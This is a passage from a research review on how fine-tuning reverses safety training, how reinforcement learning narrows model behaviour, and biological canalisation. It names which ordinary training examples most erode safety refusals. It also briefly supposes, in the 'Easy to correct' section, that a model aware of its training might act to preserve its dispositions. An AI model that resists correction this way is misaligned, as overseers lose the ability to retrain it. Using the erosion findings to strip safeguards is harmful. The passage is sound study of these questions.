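They then fine-tuned the models on either unsafe answers or Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions largely unrelated to safety. In both cases, models with narrower safety training lost their safe behaviour faster than models with broader training, even when both started with the same safety score.

The Alpaca result is the better evidence for reversion, because those data do not teach unsafe answers. But they are not fully neutral, since they mostly consist of requests followed by helpful answers, which could weaken a habit of refusing. The team had also used Alpaca to teach the models to follow instructions before the safety training began. Training on it again repeats that earlier stage, so it is not surprising that the earlier behaviour returns.

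In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on harmful advice until the models also misbehaved on other subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. A few training steps on good advice then removed most of the bad behaviour. Safe models became unsafe just as readily when trained on unsafe answers. In both directions, the models quickly returned to their original scores, however long the first round of training had lasted.

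### Which examples cause reversion

Some harmless examples damage a model's safety training far more than others. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ranked the examples in Dolly, a collection of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, by the length of the gradient each produced in a safety-trained model. A longer gradient means training on the example would change the model more. They fine-tuned copies of two models on 3,000 examples each and measured how often adversarial prompts got harmful answers.

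| Examples used for fine-tuning | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradients of middling length | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random choice | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Longest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Training on the largest gradients also left the models' outputs closer to the pre-trained model's, and further from the safety-trained model's, than training on mid-sized gradients did. This supports reversion more directly than a drop in safety alone, because a model could become unsafe without becoming more like its pre-trained version.

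The evidence for why this happens is weaker. If these examples reverse the safety training, their gradient steps should point back towards the pre-trained weights. Bach and colleagues found only a modest tendency to do so in the last layer and none in the middle layers. Many of the examples with large gradients required very short answers, while the safety-trained models tended to write long ones. Some of the reversion may therefore come from a change in answer format that then also affects refusals.

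Bach and colleagues also fine-tuned models on four tasks in a row. With ordinary training, attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B succeeded 37% of the time on average. Capping the length of the gradients lowered this only to 31%, but choosing examples with moderate gradients lowered it to 10%. So the choice of training examples affected the attack success rate more than the size of the training steps did.

The effect of further training on a disposition also depends on the subject of the new data. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a Llama 3.1 model on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. The model then scored 60% on 30 English questions about the treatment of animals. Its score fell to 36% after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples from Dolly. When it was fine-tuned on 5,000 programming examples instead, it scored 65%, which is not a statistically clear change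 from 60%.

In Huang and colleagues' terms, programming examples may have little driving force on moral answers because the kernel hardly connects the two. But the Dolly examples also lowered the model's score on a broader English test of moral reasoning, from 58% to 46%, so they may have changed how it answers moral questions in general rather than specifically undoing its training in compassion. The study used one model with 8 billion weights, and a single AI model judged the answers.

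### Traces that answers do not show

A model can return to its old behaviour without returning to its old state. To check for this, Huang and colleagues taught models a disposition, reversed it with opposite data, and then taught it again. They started the reteaching from the checkpoint where the model's score had returned to within half a percentage point of its original value for safety and film reviews, and within 3 points for harmful advice.

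Models with a longer first stage relearned the disposition faster in the third stage, although all of them started it with about the same score. Huang and colleagues call this the rehearsal priming effect. It appeared for safe answers, harmful advice, and both positive and negative film reviews. A model that has learned to give harmful advice and then unlearned it may therefore need only a few training steps on bad data to start again, even if it passed every behavioural test after the unlearning.

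The proposed explanation is that the score measures only how often the model gives aligned answers. Opposite training can return this frequency to its old value while leaving probability spread differently among the aligned answers and among the non-aligned ones. In the formula, the score depends only on π⁺, but the driving force also depends on a and b. This is similar to cryptic genetic variation in biology, where genetic differences have no visible effect until conditions change.

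Huang and colleagues also found signs of this residue before the third stage. In Gemma-2-2B models whose safety scores had returned to the original level, they measured the probability of the safe answers from the first stage. In one run, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 in the original model, −1.152 in the model whose first stage had lasted 128 steps, and −1.041 in the model whose first stage had lasted 1,024 steps. The 1,024-step model therefore gave each token about 40% more probability, on average, than the original model did.

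Part of this difference may come from the other models having learned the vocabulary and style of this kind of text, rather than from the disposition. They had trained on a lot of it, while the original model had trained on none. For positive film reviews, a first stage of 128 steps already produced about 85% of the total rise, which would fit with the models quickly learning the general style of a review. Comparing them with models trained only on the opposite data, or on neutral text of the same kind, would show how much of the residue comes from the disposition.

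Huang and colleagues regard their results as compatible with elasticity, but a pull towards pre-training cannot by itself explain them. If reversal only returned a model to its pre-trained distribution, models with the same score should be alike, however long their first stage of training had lasted. The measured differences between them mean that the return is incomplete.

Liu and colleagues also found that models that had become politically balanced by different routes differed in ways their usual answers did not reveal. They told each model to ignore earlier instructions and give the answer of the side it agreed with slightly less. After two stages of training, this changed 58% of the relevant answers in models that had been balanced since the first stage, but only 7% in those that had started out Republican-leaning and 5% in those that had started out Democratic-leaning.

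Further fine-tuning on opposing answers gave a different pattern. After three stages, it reversed 28% of the answers in models that had leaned Democratic from the first stage, but 83% in models that had started out leaning Republican and switched. A preference that later training had reversed was thus easier to change again than one the model had kept throughout, though the gap was much smaller after two stages, at 26% against 37%.

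Pre-training text can also have a lasting effect on dispositions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models that were trained on different kinds of text about AI and then given the same post-training, which included 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them about safety, followed by 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Models whose earlier text described AI more positively were still better aligned afterwards, though according to Seawell and colleagues, post-training weakened the effect.

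### Easy to correct, easy to corrupt

The formula for the alignment score works the same way for good and bad dispositions, because swapping the aligned and non-aligned answers changes the sign of the forces but not their size. If a developer can train harmful behaviour out of a model in a few steps, the model may therefore lose its safe behaviour in a few steps too, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The risk is greatest for models whose weights anyone can download and fine-tune.

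If further training can easily correct a system, it can also easily corrupt it. Making every disposition hard to change would protect the good ones but also preserve the developer's mistakes. A developer may therefore want selective plasticity, where the model changes readily under corrective training but very little under corrupting or unrelated training.

Choosing the training data carefully can give a model limited protection from accidental damage in routine updates. When Bach and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on examples with the smallest gradients, attacks succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 6% for examples with mid-sized gradients. The model scored slightly lower on the new tasks, at 56.3% against 58.1%. This method offers no protection against someone who chooses the data to corrupt the model.

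Developers can also try to make good dispositions more durable by training on varied examples, as Huang and colleagues recommend, or by teaching them early and never reversing them. Both approaches would also make bad dispositions more durable. If a model learned harmful behaviour early and from varied data, a short round of training might not remove it. A model that understands how its developers train it may also act in ways that preserve its dispositions, good or bad.

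## How reinforcement learning narrows the behaviour a model samples

In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from answers it produces itself, so it cannot be rewarded for a good answer it never produces. The variety of its answers therefore limits what it can learn from this training, and the training tends to reduce that variety.

### The push on a rare behaviour

Suppose a model chooses among a few behaviours, and the network computes a number z_i, called a logit, for each. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

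π_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

If behaviour i earns reward r_i, the mean reward is r̄ = Σ_j π_j r_j. Raising z_i slightly raises π_i at the rate π_i(1 − π_i) and lowers each other π_j at the rate π_i π_j. Adding up the effects on the mean reward gives

∂r̄/∂z_i = π_i r_i − π_i Σ_j π_j r_j = π_i (r_i − r̄)

Before multiplying by the learning rate, the expected change in a behaviour's logit is positive if the behaviour's reward is above the mean. The change is also proportional to how often the model already shows that behaviour.

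| Behaviour | Probability | Reward | Expected push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.000035 |
| B | 0.2999 | 0.5 | −0.000015 |
| C | 0.0001 | 1 | +0.00005 |

C's reward is twice that of the others, but its push is only about 0.00005. If C had a probability of 10%, the push would be 0.045, or 900 times as large.

The training program estimates each update from a batch of samples. A batch of 64 contains answer C with probability 1 − 0.9999^64, which is about 0.6%. In all other batches, every answer scores 0.5, so the model learns nothing. GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, divides each reward difference by the spread of rewards among them. This increases the effect of a rare success on the update but doesn't make the model sample one any sooner.

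Now suppose B earns 0.6. B's logit gets a push of 0.021, more than 400 times C's. By the time B's probability reaches 99%, C's has fallen from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 46,000, even though C has the highest reward and the expected push on its logit was always upwards.

This calculation treats the behaviours as separate. In a real network, a gradient step on one answer also changes the probability of other answers, so training on related answers can make a behaviour more likely before the model has sampled it. Much of the disagreement about reinforcement learning is over how much new behaviour a model can gain this way.

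### Entropy falls early in training

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability:

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

Entropy is zero if the model always chooses the same option. The distribution over the three behaviours starts with an entropy of 0.61, which drops to about 0.06 once B has 99% of the probability. For language models, *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) calculates the entropy of each next-token distribution and averages it over the tokens in the model's answers.

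Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured how entropy changes when developers do nothing to maintain it. Cui and colleagues used three reinforcement-learning algorithms on eleven open models from four families. After 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. The relation between the two fitted the formula

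R = −a e^H + b

where R is performance on test questions and a and b are fitted constants. At zero entropy, the formula predicts a ceiling of b − a.

Rewarding what a model already does often lowers its entropy. If a model chooses between two answers and gives the right one 90% of the time, training moves it towards 100% and entropy falls. If it gives the right one only 10% of the time, entropy rises until both answers are equally likely and then falls. For a small step, the general rule is

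ΔH ≈ −Cov( ln π(a), Δz(a) )

where a is a token, Δz(a) is the change in its logit, and the covariance is positive when the more probable tokens are also the ones that training strengthens. Cui and colleagues found that it stayed mostly positive throughout training.

The formula for R does not show that a model must lose entropy to improve. Lowering the sampling temperature reduces entropy by sharpening the output distribution, but it teaches the model nothing. Cui and colleagues also got better results at much higher entropy by modifying the training, so the ceiling depends on the training method.

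Entropy is also a poor guide to whether a rare behaviour has survived. In the example, C contributes only 0.0009 of the initial 0.61. Average token entropy may also not match the variety of a model's answers. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that some trained models became more uncertain in their token choices on average, while their final answers became less varied.

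### Base models overtake trained ones

Researchers therefore also count how many problems a model can solve if it has many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability p per attempt, the expected value is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The rewards came from automatic checks of the final answer or program. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the models they started from caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about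 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem.

They also trained a model with 7 billion weights themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
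| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement on test problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. After that, the model improved mainly on its training problems while its coverage of test problems shrank. Pass@256 fell on the training problems too, from 67.2% to 64.3%. With 128 prompts per step, the model had gone through the training set about 29 times by the end, so some of the narrowing may come from repeating a small set of problems.

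The choice of algorithm also mattered slightly. In a comparison of six algorithms, three finished with a test pass@256 just above the base model's 69.1%, the highest at 69.7%. These differences are too small to show wider coverage, but they are evidence that a large loss doesn't occur in every case.

Yue and colleagues listed the problems each model solved at least once, to see which ones it gained or lost through training. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a selection of programming problems, a different starting model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

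### What pass@k can prove

A lower pass@k can mean that solutions have become rarer without disappearing. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 61%. With 4,096 attempts, the trained model would still solve both problems almost every time, but further reinforcement learning will rarely sample a solution to the second.

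A correct final answer can be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on AIME problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved seven of these, and they could judge six. Five of the six had at least one correct solution with valid reasoning, compared with four out of six for the trained model. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing is much less of a problem because a solution has to pass a set of tests.

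Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. As part of their evidence, they measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, and found that these answers resembled ones the base model tends to give. But they did this for only two AIME problems, which is little evidence about all the problems a trained model can solve.

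A higher pass@k is equally hard to interpret. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 1%, pass@1024 rises from about 10% to almost 100%, even if the model learns no new solutions. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that changing only the frequencies of existing strategies can raise or lower coverage. Pass@k depends mostly on problems with success rates near 1/k.

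In practice, coverage fell on some tasks and rose on others. After 200 steps of GRPO on mathematics, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights covered fewer AIME 2024 problems than before. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, the model's success rate in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) rose from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming problems, mathematics training and training that included code changed coverage in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues found that, overall, more problems lost their verified solutions than gained them across the benchmarks.

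Cheng and colleagues also classified the strategies in the Qwen3 model's answers, using 16 answers per question before training and 16 after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may be new, but a strategy that the base model uses 1% of the time has an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

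### Training that preserves exploration

Developers can try to keep a model's samples varied while it trains. Standard methods stop rewarding an update once it has raised a token's probability by a set proportion, often 20%. A token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 80% can rise to 96%. "Clip-higher" raises this limit so that rare tokens can gain probability faster. Developers can also add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a fixed reference model.

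Cui and colleagues instead restrict updates on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running their method, reports that one version kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary GRPO once GRPO's entropy had levelled off. That version raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 45.8% to 52.2% for a model with 32 billion weights, and from 38.6% to 40.6% for one with 7 billion. Clip-higher reached 47.2% and 38.8% on the same models.

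Sampling more answers for each prompt also makes rare successes easier to find. The mathematical analysis in *BroRL* (2025) attributes some losses of correct answers to the effect of answers that were not sampled. In its simulations, these losses disappeared when the sample was large enough.

*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that too much entropy overwhelms the learning signal, and that clip-higher prevents an early entropy collapse but not a later stall in performance.

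NVIDIA combined clip-higher, a small KL penalty and a high sampling temperature in *Scaling Up RL* (2025). The company trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 16,000 processor-hours on 136,000 tasks in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. On its own, a high temperature only delayed the fall in entropy.

Training still stalled or became unstable at times. A KL penalty can cause this by holding the model close to an outdated reference, so the team periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and cleared the optimiser's running averages. When the team extended the first run without a reset, performance on programming problems dropped sharply. Scores improved again after a reset with otherwise unchanged settings. The team reset the reference and the averages together, so the result does not show which one helped. Later resets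 often came with other changes, such as new data or more samples per prompt.

The model's pass@1 rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format, which the starting model often did not follow. NVIDIA reported only average scores in this study, not pass@k, so the results show that training can continue for longer but not that the model reached solutions the starting model could not.

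*ProRL*, an earlier paper by many of the same researchers, does make that claim. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) describes it as finding that, after prolonged training, a model solved some problems that the base model did not solve even with extensive sampling. Yue and colleagues had compared mostly shorter or less varied training, so both results can be right. Yue and colleagues also found that a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so a penalty that maintains entropy in one training run may narrow coverage in another.

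### Building new procedures from old parts

Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language so that they could check whether a seemingly new strategy was already in its pre-training text, which nobody can do with an ordinary language model. The model learned rules for replacing short strings with single letters. In reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a long string to a target letter, and the reward depended only on the format and the final letter.

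Solving the harder problems one rule at a time would have exceeded the model's limit of 256 tokens, so the model needed shortcuts that never appeared in pre-training. For example, if the rules turn *ae* into *c* and *bc* into *a*, a valid shortcut turns *bae* directly into *a*.

On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the pre-trained model solved none in 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at both levels within 16 attempts, although it had not trained on either. It first got better at applying single rules, then began to combine them. Combined steps overtook single ones after about 12,500 training iterations.

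The solutions may have had a nonzero probability at the start, since no success in 16,384 attempts per level is compatible with an average success rate of about 1 in 5,500. But at such a rate, the model would have had very little chance of learning complete solutions by sampling them directly. Instead, it learned shortcuts on easier problems, where it could sometimes succeed, and then used them on harder ones. The worked example with A, B and C leaves out this kind of reuse because its behaviours have no parts in common.

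The model did not reliably develop shortcuts when its pre-training examples contained single replacements but few chains of them, even if the total number of replacements was the same. Training the model to imitate its own successful answers was less effective than GRPO. With imitation, the model improved quickly at first and then levelled off, partly because it copied invalid steps that happened to occur in successful answers. GRPO also learns from failures, so it can suppress steps that are more common in wrong answers.

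The team repeated the test on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, this time asking it to simplify logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems per level, within 16 attempts, on four levels too long to solve step by step. Before reinforcement learning, it had rarely solved any of these problems, even in 1,024 attempts. Every success used at least one valid shortcut, and in seven of nine cases the model correctly applied a type of shortcut that training had never required.

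### Narrow samples and lost plasticity

A model that never samples a behaviour may still be able to learn it from examples. When a supervised example shows behaviour i, the push on its logit is

∂ ln π_i / ∂z_i = 1 − π_i

For C, which has a probability of 0.0001, the push from training on an example is 0.9999, about 20,000 times the expected push from reinforcement learning. The example supplies the answer that the model would otherwise have to find by chance. The network can be equally plastic in both cases.

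The logic-circuit experiment used this difference. Its circuits had made-up symbols, so Abdulsalam and colleagues had to teach the model what the symbols meant with worked examples before reinforcement learning could build on that knowledge. Yue and colleagues found a similar advantage for training on examples from a stronger model. A 7-billion-weight model trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested, unlike the version trained by reinforcement learning.

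Neither experiment tested whether examples work as well on a model already narrowed by long reinforcement learning. Such a model could also have lost plasticity, for instance through dormant units or growing weights. Researchers could check by training copies of the base model and the narrowed model on the same unfamiliar examples. If both learned equally well, the narrowed model's problem would be sampling, not plasticity. Its narrowness could still make new dispositions less stable, because narrow output distributions strengthen the rebound force.

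Supervised training on examples also narrows a model's behaviour. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematical model, reinforcement learning strengthens every successful strategy the AI model samples, whereas supervised training strengthens only the strategies in the examples. Their supervised models also lost performance on a wider range of other tasks than the models trained with reinforcement learning. Gemma, which was trained on examples from a Qwen model, lost more than Qwen did.

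### Widening a narrowed model

Most of the evidence on exploration concerns preventing a collapse, and there is less evidence that a narrowed model can recover. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of trained models until their entropy matched that of the base models. This improved pass@k slightly, but the trained models still covered fewer problems than the base models. A higher temperature spreads probability over all alternatives, including useless ones, so it can restore entropy without restoring the lost solutions.

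NVIDIA's resets are evidence that training can start making progress again after a stall. But NVIDIA had maintained the model's entropy from the start, so its experiment does not show that a model can recover from a full entropy collapse. In a late stage of training, a high sampling temperature again led to better progress than a low one, which suggests that the model still had useful alternatives to find.

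Supervised training could also widen a model's distribution directly. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proposes raising the probability of unlikely tokens and lowering that of overconfident choices. To recover lost solutions, a developer who kept the base model could collect its rare correct answers and train the narrowed model on them. A convincing test would leave out some of the problems the narrowed model no longer solves and check whether pass@k recovered on those too, because success on the training problems alone could be memorisation.

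## Canalisation and the variation it hides

Two language models can give the same answers and still respond differently to further training. Similarly, animals that look alike can carry genetic differences that show only when conditions change. The embryologist and geneticist Conrad Waddington began to study why in the 1940s, and used the word canalisation for the tendency of development to reach the same outcome despite genetic or environmental disturbance.

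Waddington's *The Role of Genes in the Epigenetic System* (1956) illustrates this with the wing of the fruit fly. In the wing genes he had studied, a mutation in only one of the fly's two copies made no noticeable difference, presumably because development tolerates a change up to some threshold. Tissue also develops along distinct paths, becoming a leg or a wing, and experimenters find it hard to turn it into something in between. But development is less stable at certain stages, such as when the wing contracts in the pupa, and a brief heat shock at these stages can produce the same defect as a mutation.

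### Balls and valleys

Waddington pictured development as a landscape. An early version from 1940 was a sketch of a river flowing into a delta. In the better-known 1957 version, a ball sits at the top of a slope with branching valleys. Navis explains in *Epigenetic Landscape* that the ball is a cell and each valley is a path towards one type of tissue. At a fork, a push can send the ball into either valley. Past the fork, the same push only moves it partway up the valley's side, and it rolls back.

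A second drawing shows the landscape from below, as a sheet that strings pull into shape. The strings run to pegs in the ground, which stand for genes. A mutation changes the pull of some strings, which may make a valley shallower without changing where the ball ends up. Two animals can therefore reach the same outcome even though a smaller push would have changed it in one than in the other. The picture has no units, so it does not show how large that push must be.

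### Making an acquired trait hereditary

*Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (Waddington, 1953) reports a breeding experiment that tested for such hidden differences. Waddington kept fruit fly pupae from a wild Edinburgh stock at 40°C for four hours. About a third developed wings with a gap in one of the small cross-veins, a defect that never appeared in the stock under normal conditions. He then bred one line only from flies that had developed the gap and another only from flies that had not, repeating the heat shock in every generation.

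| Generation | Flies with the gap, line selected for it | Flies with the gap, line selected against it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 34% | 34% |
| 4 | 36% | 18% |
| 5 | 62% | 34% |
| 10 | 71% | 24% |
| 14 | 79% | 8% |
| 16 | 85% | 7% |
| 20 | 98% | 23% |
| 23 | 97% | 14% |

The jump at generation 5 is partly due to a change in method. From then on, Waddington gave the shock only to pupae aged 21 to 23 hours, when it worked best, and the defect became more common in both lines. He had no good explanation for why the defect later returned in the line selected against it.

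He also raised some flies from the first line without heat shock. The gap first appeared in a few of these flies in generation 14, and by generation 16 1–2% of them had it. By breeding from the flies that had it, he obtained four lines in which 67% to 95% of flies had the gap at a constant 25°C and nearly all had it at 18°C. A trait that had needed a heat shock now appeared without one, a change Waddington called genetic assimilation.

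The flies responded to selection from the start, so the founders must already have differed genetically in how they reacted to heat, and the heat did not have to create the trait's genetic basis. Crosses between the lines showed that several genes were involved. *Conrad Waddington and the origin of epigenetics* reports that Waddington tried and failed to produce assimilation in inbred lines, whose members are genetically very similar.

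He proposed that selection had not only made the response more frequent but also deepened a new valley, until development followed it without the heat. A simpler explanation also fits the numbers. Suppose many genes each add a little to a score, and a fly develops the gap if its score passes 10. The founders' scores average 6.5, with a standard deviation of 1, and a heat shock adds 3. About 31% of shocked flies pass the threshold, compared with about 1 in 4,000 unshocked ones. If selection raises the average to 8, about 84% of shocked flies and 2% of unshocked ones pass it.

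These figures are close to those of generation 16, though the example ignores the change in the timing of the shock. Waddington suggested that the genes' effects add up and that the founders never had enough of these genes to cross a threshold. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for hidden genetic differences and weaker evidence for a new canalised path.

Later work mostly supports the role of existing variation. Waddington also treated fly embryos with ether and selected for a defect that resembles a second pair of wings. Within 30 generations, the defect appeared in untreated flies. According to *Inheritance of Acquired Traits in Insects and Other Animals*, a repeat in 1996 found that selection had favoured particular variants of the gene *Ubx*. *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations* (Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues, 2025) traced the assimilation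 of extra wing veins, even in inbred populations, to variants already present in the flies' regulatory DNA, which controls when genes are active. New mutations can also contribute. The genetics blog Genes to Genomes reports that Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues repeated Waddington's heat-shock experiment with modern sequencing and found cases of assimilation driven by new mutations.

### Where canalisation comes from

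Canalisation covers both robustness to environmental changes, such as in temperature or food, and robustness to mutation. An organism can have one without the other, so anyone who describes a trait as canalised should specify which kind of robustness they mean.

Selection can favour robustness to environmental change directly, because every animal meets changes in its surroundings. Robustness to mutation brings a much smaller immediate benefit. If a new mutation would ruin a trait in one offspring in 1,000, complete protection saves at most that one. Direct selection for this protection is therefore most plausible in viruses and microbes with large populations and high mutation rates. In other organisms, robustness to mutation may be a by-product of robustness to environmental change.

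Canalisation may also follow from how genes control one another. In mice, the face develops normally as long as the activity of *Fgf8*, a gene that guides its growth, stays above about 40% of the usual level. A mutation that reduces activity from 100% to 60% has almost no effect on the face because the response is so flat in that range, so no separate protective mechanism is necessary.

Kadelka (2026), in *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks*, describes such control with Boolean rules, in which every gene is either on (1) or off (0). A rule is canalising if one value of one input fixes the output whatever the other inputs do. An example is

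output = x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃)

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | either | either | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | either | 0 |

If x₁ is on, the output is on regardless of x₂ and x₃. Across all eight input combinations, flipping one input at random changes the output 42% of the time. Under a rule that turns the output on only when an odd number of inputs are on, every flip changes the output.

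Canalising rules are rare among random rules with many inputs, but they make up nearly all the rules in published Boolean models of real gene networks. Kadelka gives three possible and compatible reasons. Selection may favour organisms that develop reliably. Selection may also favour canalisation because hidden variation helps a lineage adapt later. Finally, the biochemistry of gene control, in which proteins often act together or respond only above a threshold, may produce such rules by itself. Kadelka also warns that some modellers assume canalising rules when they reconstruct a network from sparse data, which makes the rules look more common than they are.

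Siegal and Bergman (2002), in *Waddington's canalization revisited*, offer a fourth explanation. In their computer model, selection removed only networks whose gene activity never settled down. The survivors became less sensitive to mutations, even though selection rewarded neither a particular phenotype nor robustness itself. It is therefore risky to infer that evolution selected for robustness just because an organism is robust.

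Canalisation doesn't make every part of a system equally stable. In Boolean networks, canalising rules make a disturbed network more likely to end up in the same final state as an undisturbed one. But Kadelka reports that the final states are less stable than the states that lead to them. The canalising rules bring the final states closer together, so a small change can more easily move a network from one to another. In Waddington's picture, the valley's sides would be steep along most of its length but lower near the bottom.

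### Cryptic genetic variation

The Boolean rule also shows how robustness can hide genetic differences. Suppose one animal has both x₂ and x₃ on, and another has x₂ on but x₃ off. While x₁ is on, both animals have the same output. If stress turns x₁ off, the output stays on in the first animal and goes off in the second. This hidden difference is an example of cryptic genetic variation.

The best-known candidate for a real gene that acts like x₁ is the one for Hsp90, a protein that helps many other proteins fold into their working shapes. Rutherford and Lindquist (1998), in *Hsp90 as a capacitor for morphological evolution*, studied flies with one defective and one working copy of this gene. A small share had abnormal eyes, wings, legs or other body parts. A drug that blocks Hsp90 had similar effects. *Hsp90 depletion goes wild* notes that the type of abnormality depended on the strain of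 fly, which suggests that each strain carried its own hidden variants.

Rutherford and Lindquist then bred from the abnormal flies, as Waddington had done. *Hsp90 Inhibitors and the Reduction of Anti-Cancer Drug Resistance* reports that after several generations nearly 100% of the flies had the abnormality, and that it persisted even when crosses restored the normal Hsp90 gene. Selection had brought together enough of the variants to produce the trait even when Hsp90 worked normally.

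They compared Hsp90 to a capacitor, which stores electric charge and releases it later. Under normal conditions, Hsp90 would hide the effects of genetic variants, so the variants could accumulate. In a harsh environment, heat or poison damages many proteins, which then occupy the available Hsp90. The hidden variants would then show their effects, just when the population needed new traits. *Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map* describes experiments in yeast and the plant *Arabidopsis* that also found that disturbing Hsp90 reveals heritable differences.

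### Objections to the capacitor

Showing that Hsp90 affects variation is much easier than showing that it evolved to store variation. Cells need Hsp90 to fold proteins, which is enough to explain why selection preserves it. Storing variation helps only later, if conditions change and some of the variants turn out to be useful.

Carey, Gorman and Rutherford (2006), in *Modularity and Intrinsic Evolvability of Hsp90-Buffered Change*, tested critics' argument that such large abnormalities are always harmful, so evolution could not use them. They bred six closely related lines of flies for and against a deformed eye, until the trait was up to 120 times as common in some lines as in others. The lines did not differ measurably in viability, lifespan or competitive fitness. This weakens the objection, but a trait that does no measurable harm in a laboratory may not be useful in the wild.

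Some evidence suggests that this kind of variation can be useful. In the Mexican cavefish, blocking Hsp90 makes eye socket size more variable, and the low conductivity of cave water causes a similar stress response. This variation could have helped cave populations evolve to lose their eyes. *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal* (2025) also argues that a reduction in eye size involving the gene *atonal* is useful.

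Another problem is that some of the variation may be new rather than previously hidden. Flies need Hsp90 to make small RNA molecules that silence transposons, pieces of DNA that copy themselves to new positions. If a fly has too little Hsp90, transposons can move and cause new mutations. According to *HSP90 Molecular Chaperones, Metabolic Rewiring, and Epigenetics*, Ruden and colleagues proposed that changes in how cells package their DNA also contribute. Either process could produce heritable abnormalities without any hidden variation.

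The most direct challenge to the idea that Hsp90 is a general buffer comes from yeast. *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90* (Geiler-Samerotte, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) compared variants from natural populations with mutations that selection had had little chance to remove. Hsp90 tended to reduce the effects of the natural variants but increase those of the new mutations. Selection can explain the difference, because it removes harmful variants whose effects Hsp90 exposes and leaves those whose effects it hides. Studying only the surviving variants therefore gives the impression that Hsp90 protects against mutations in general.

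Waddington's flies are also evidence for cryptic variation, so the case for it does not depend on this dispute. The capacitor theory is the further claim that one protein hides variation on a large scale and that this has helped populations adapt.

### How a robust organism can evolve

More than 95% of single-letter changes in the DNA of the worm *C. elegans* have no detectable effect. Biologists can delete any one of about 90% of the genes of the bacterium *E. coli* without killing it. If most mutations change nothing, selection has few differences to act on, so robust organisms should evolve slowly.

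*Network Hubs Buffer Environmental Variation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* describes one way a robust system can still change. Its robustness may fail under stress or after certain mutations, releasing the variation it has hidden. In *Robustness and evolvability* (2008), the evolutionary biologist Andreas Wagner found another way, which doesn't require robustness to fail.

Wagner used RNA, a chain built from four kinds of chemical letters that folds back on itself. The sequence is the genotype, and the folded structure, which a computer program can predict, is the phenotype. Many sequences fold into the same structure, and those connected by single-letter changes that preserve it form a genotype network. A population can move through this network by mutation while its phenotype stays the same.

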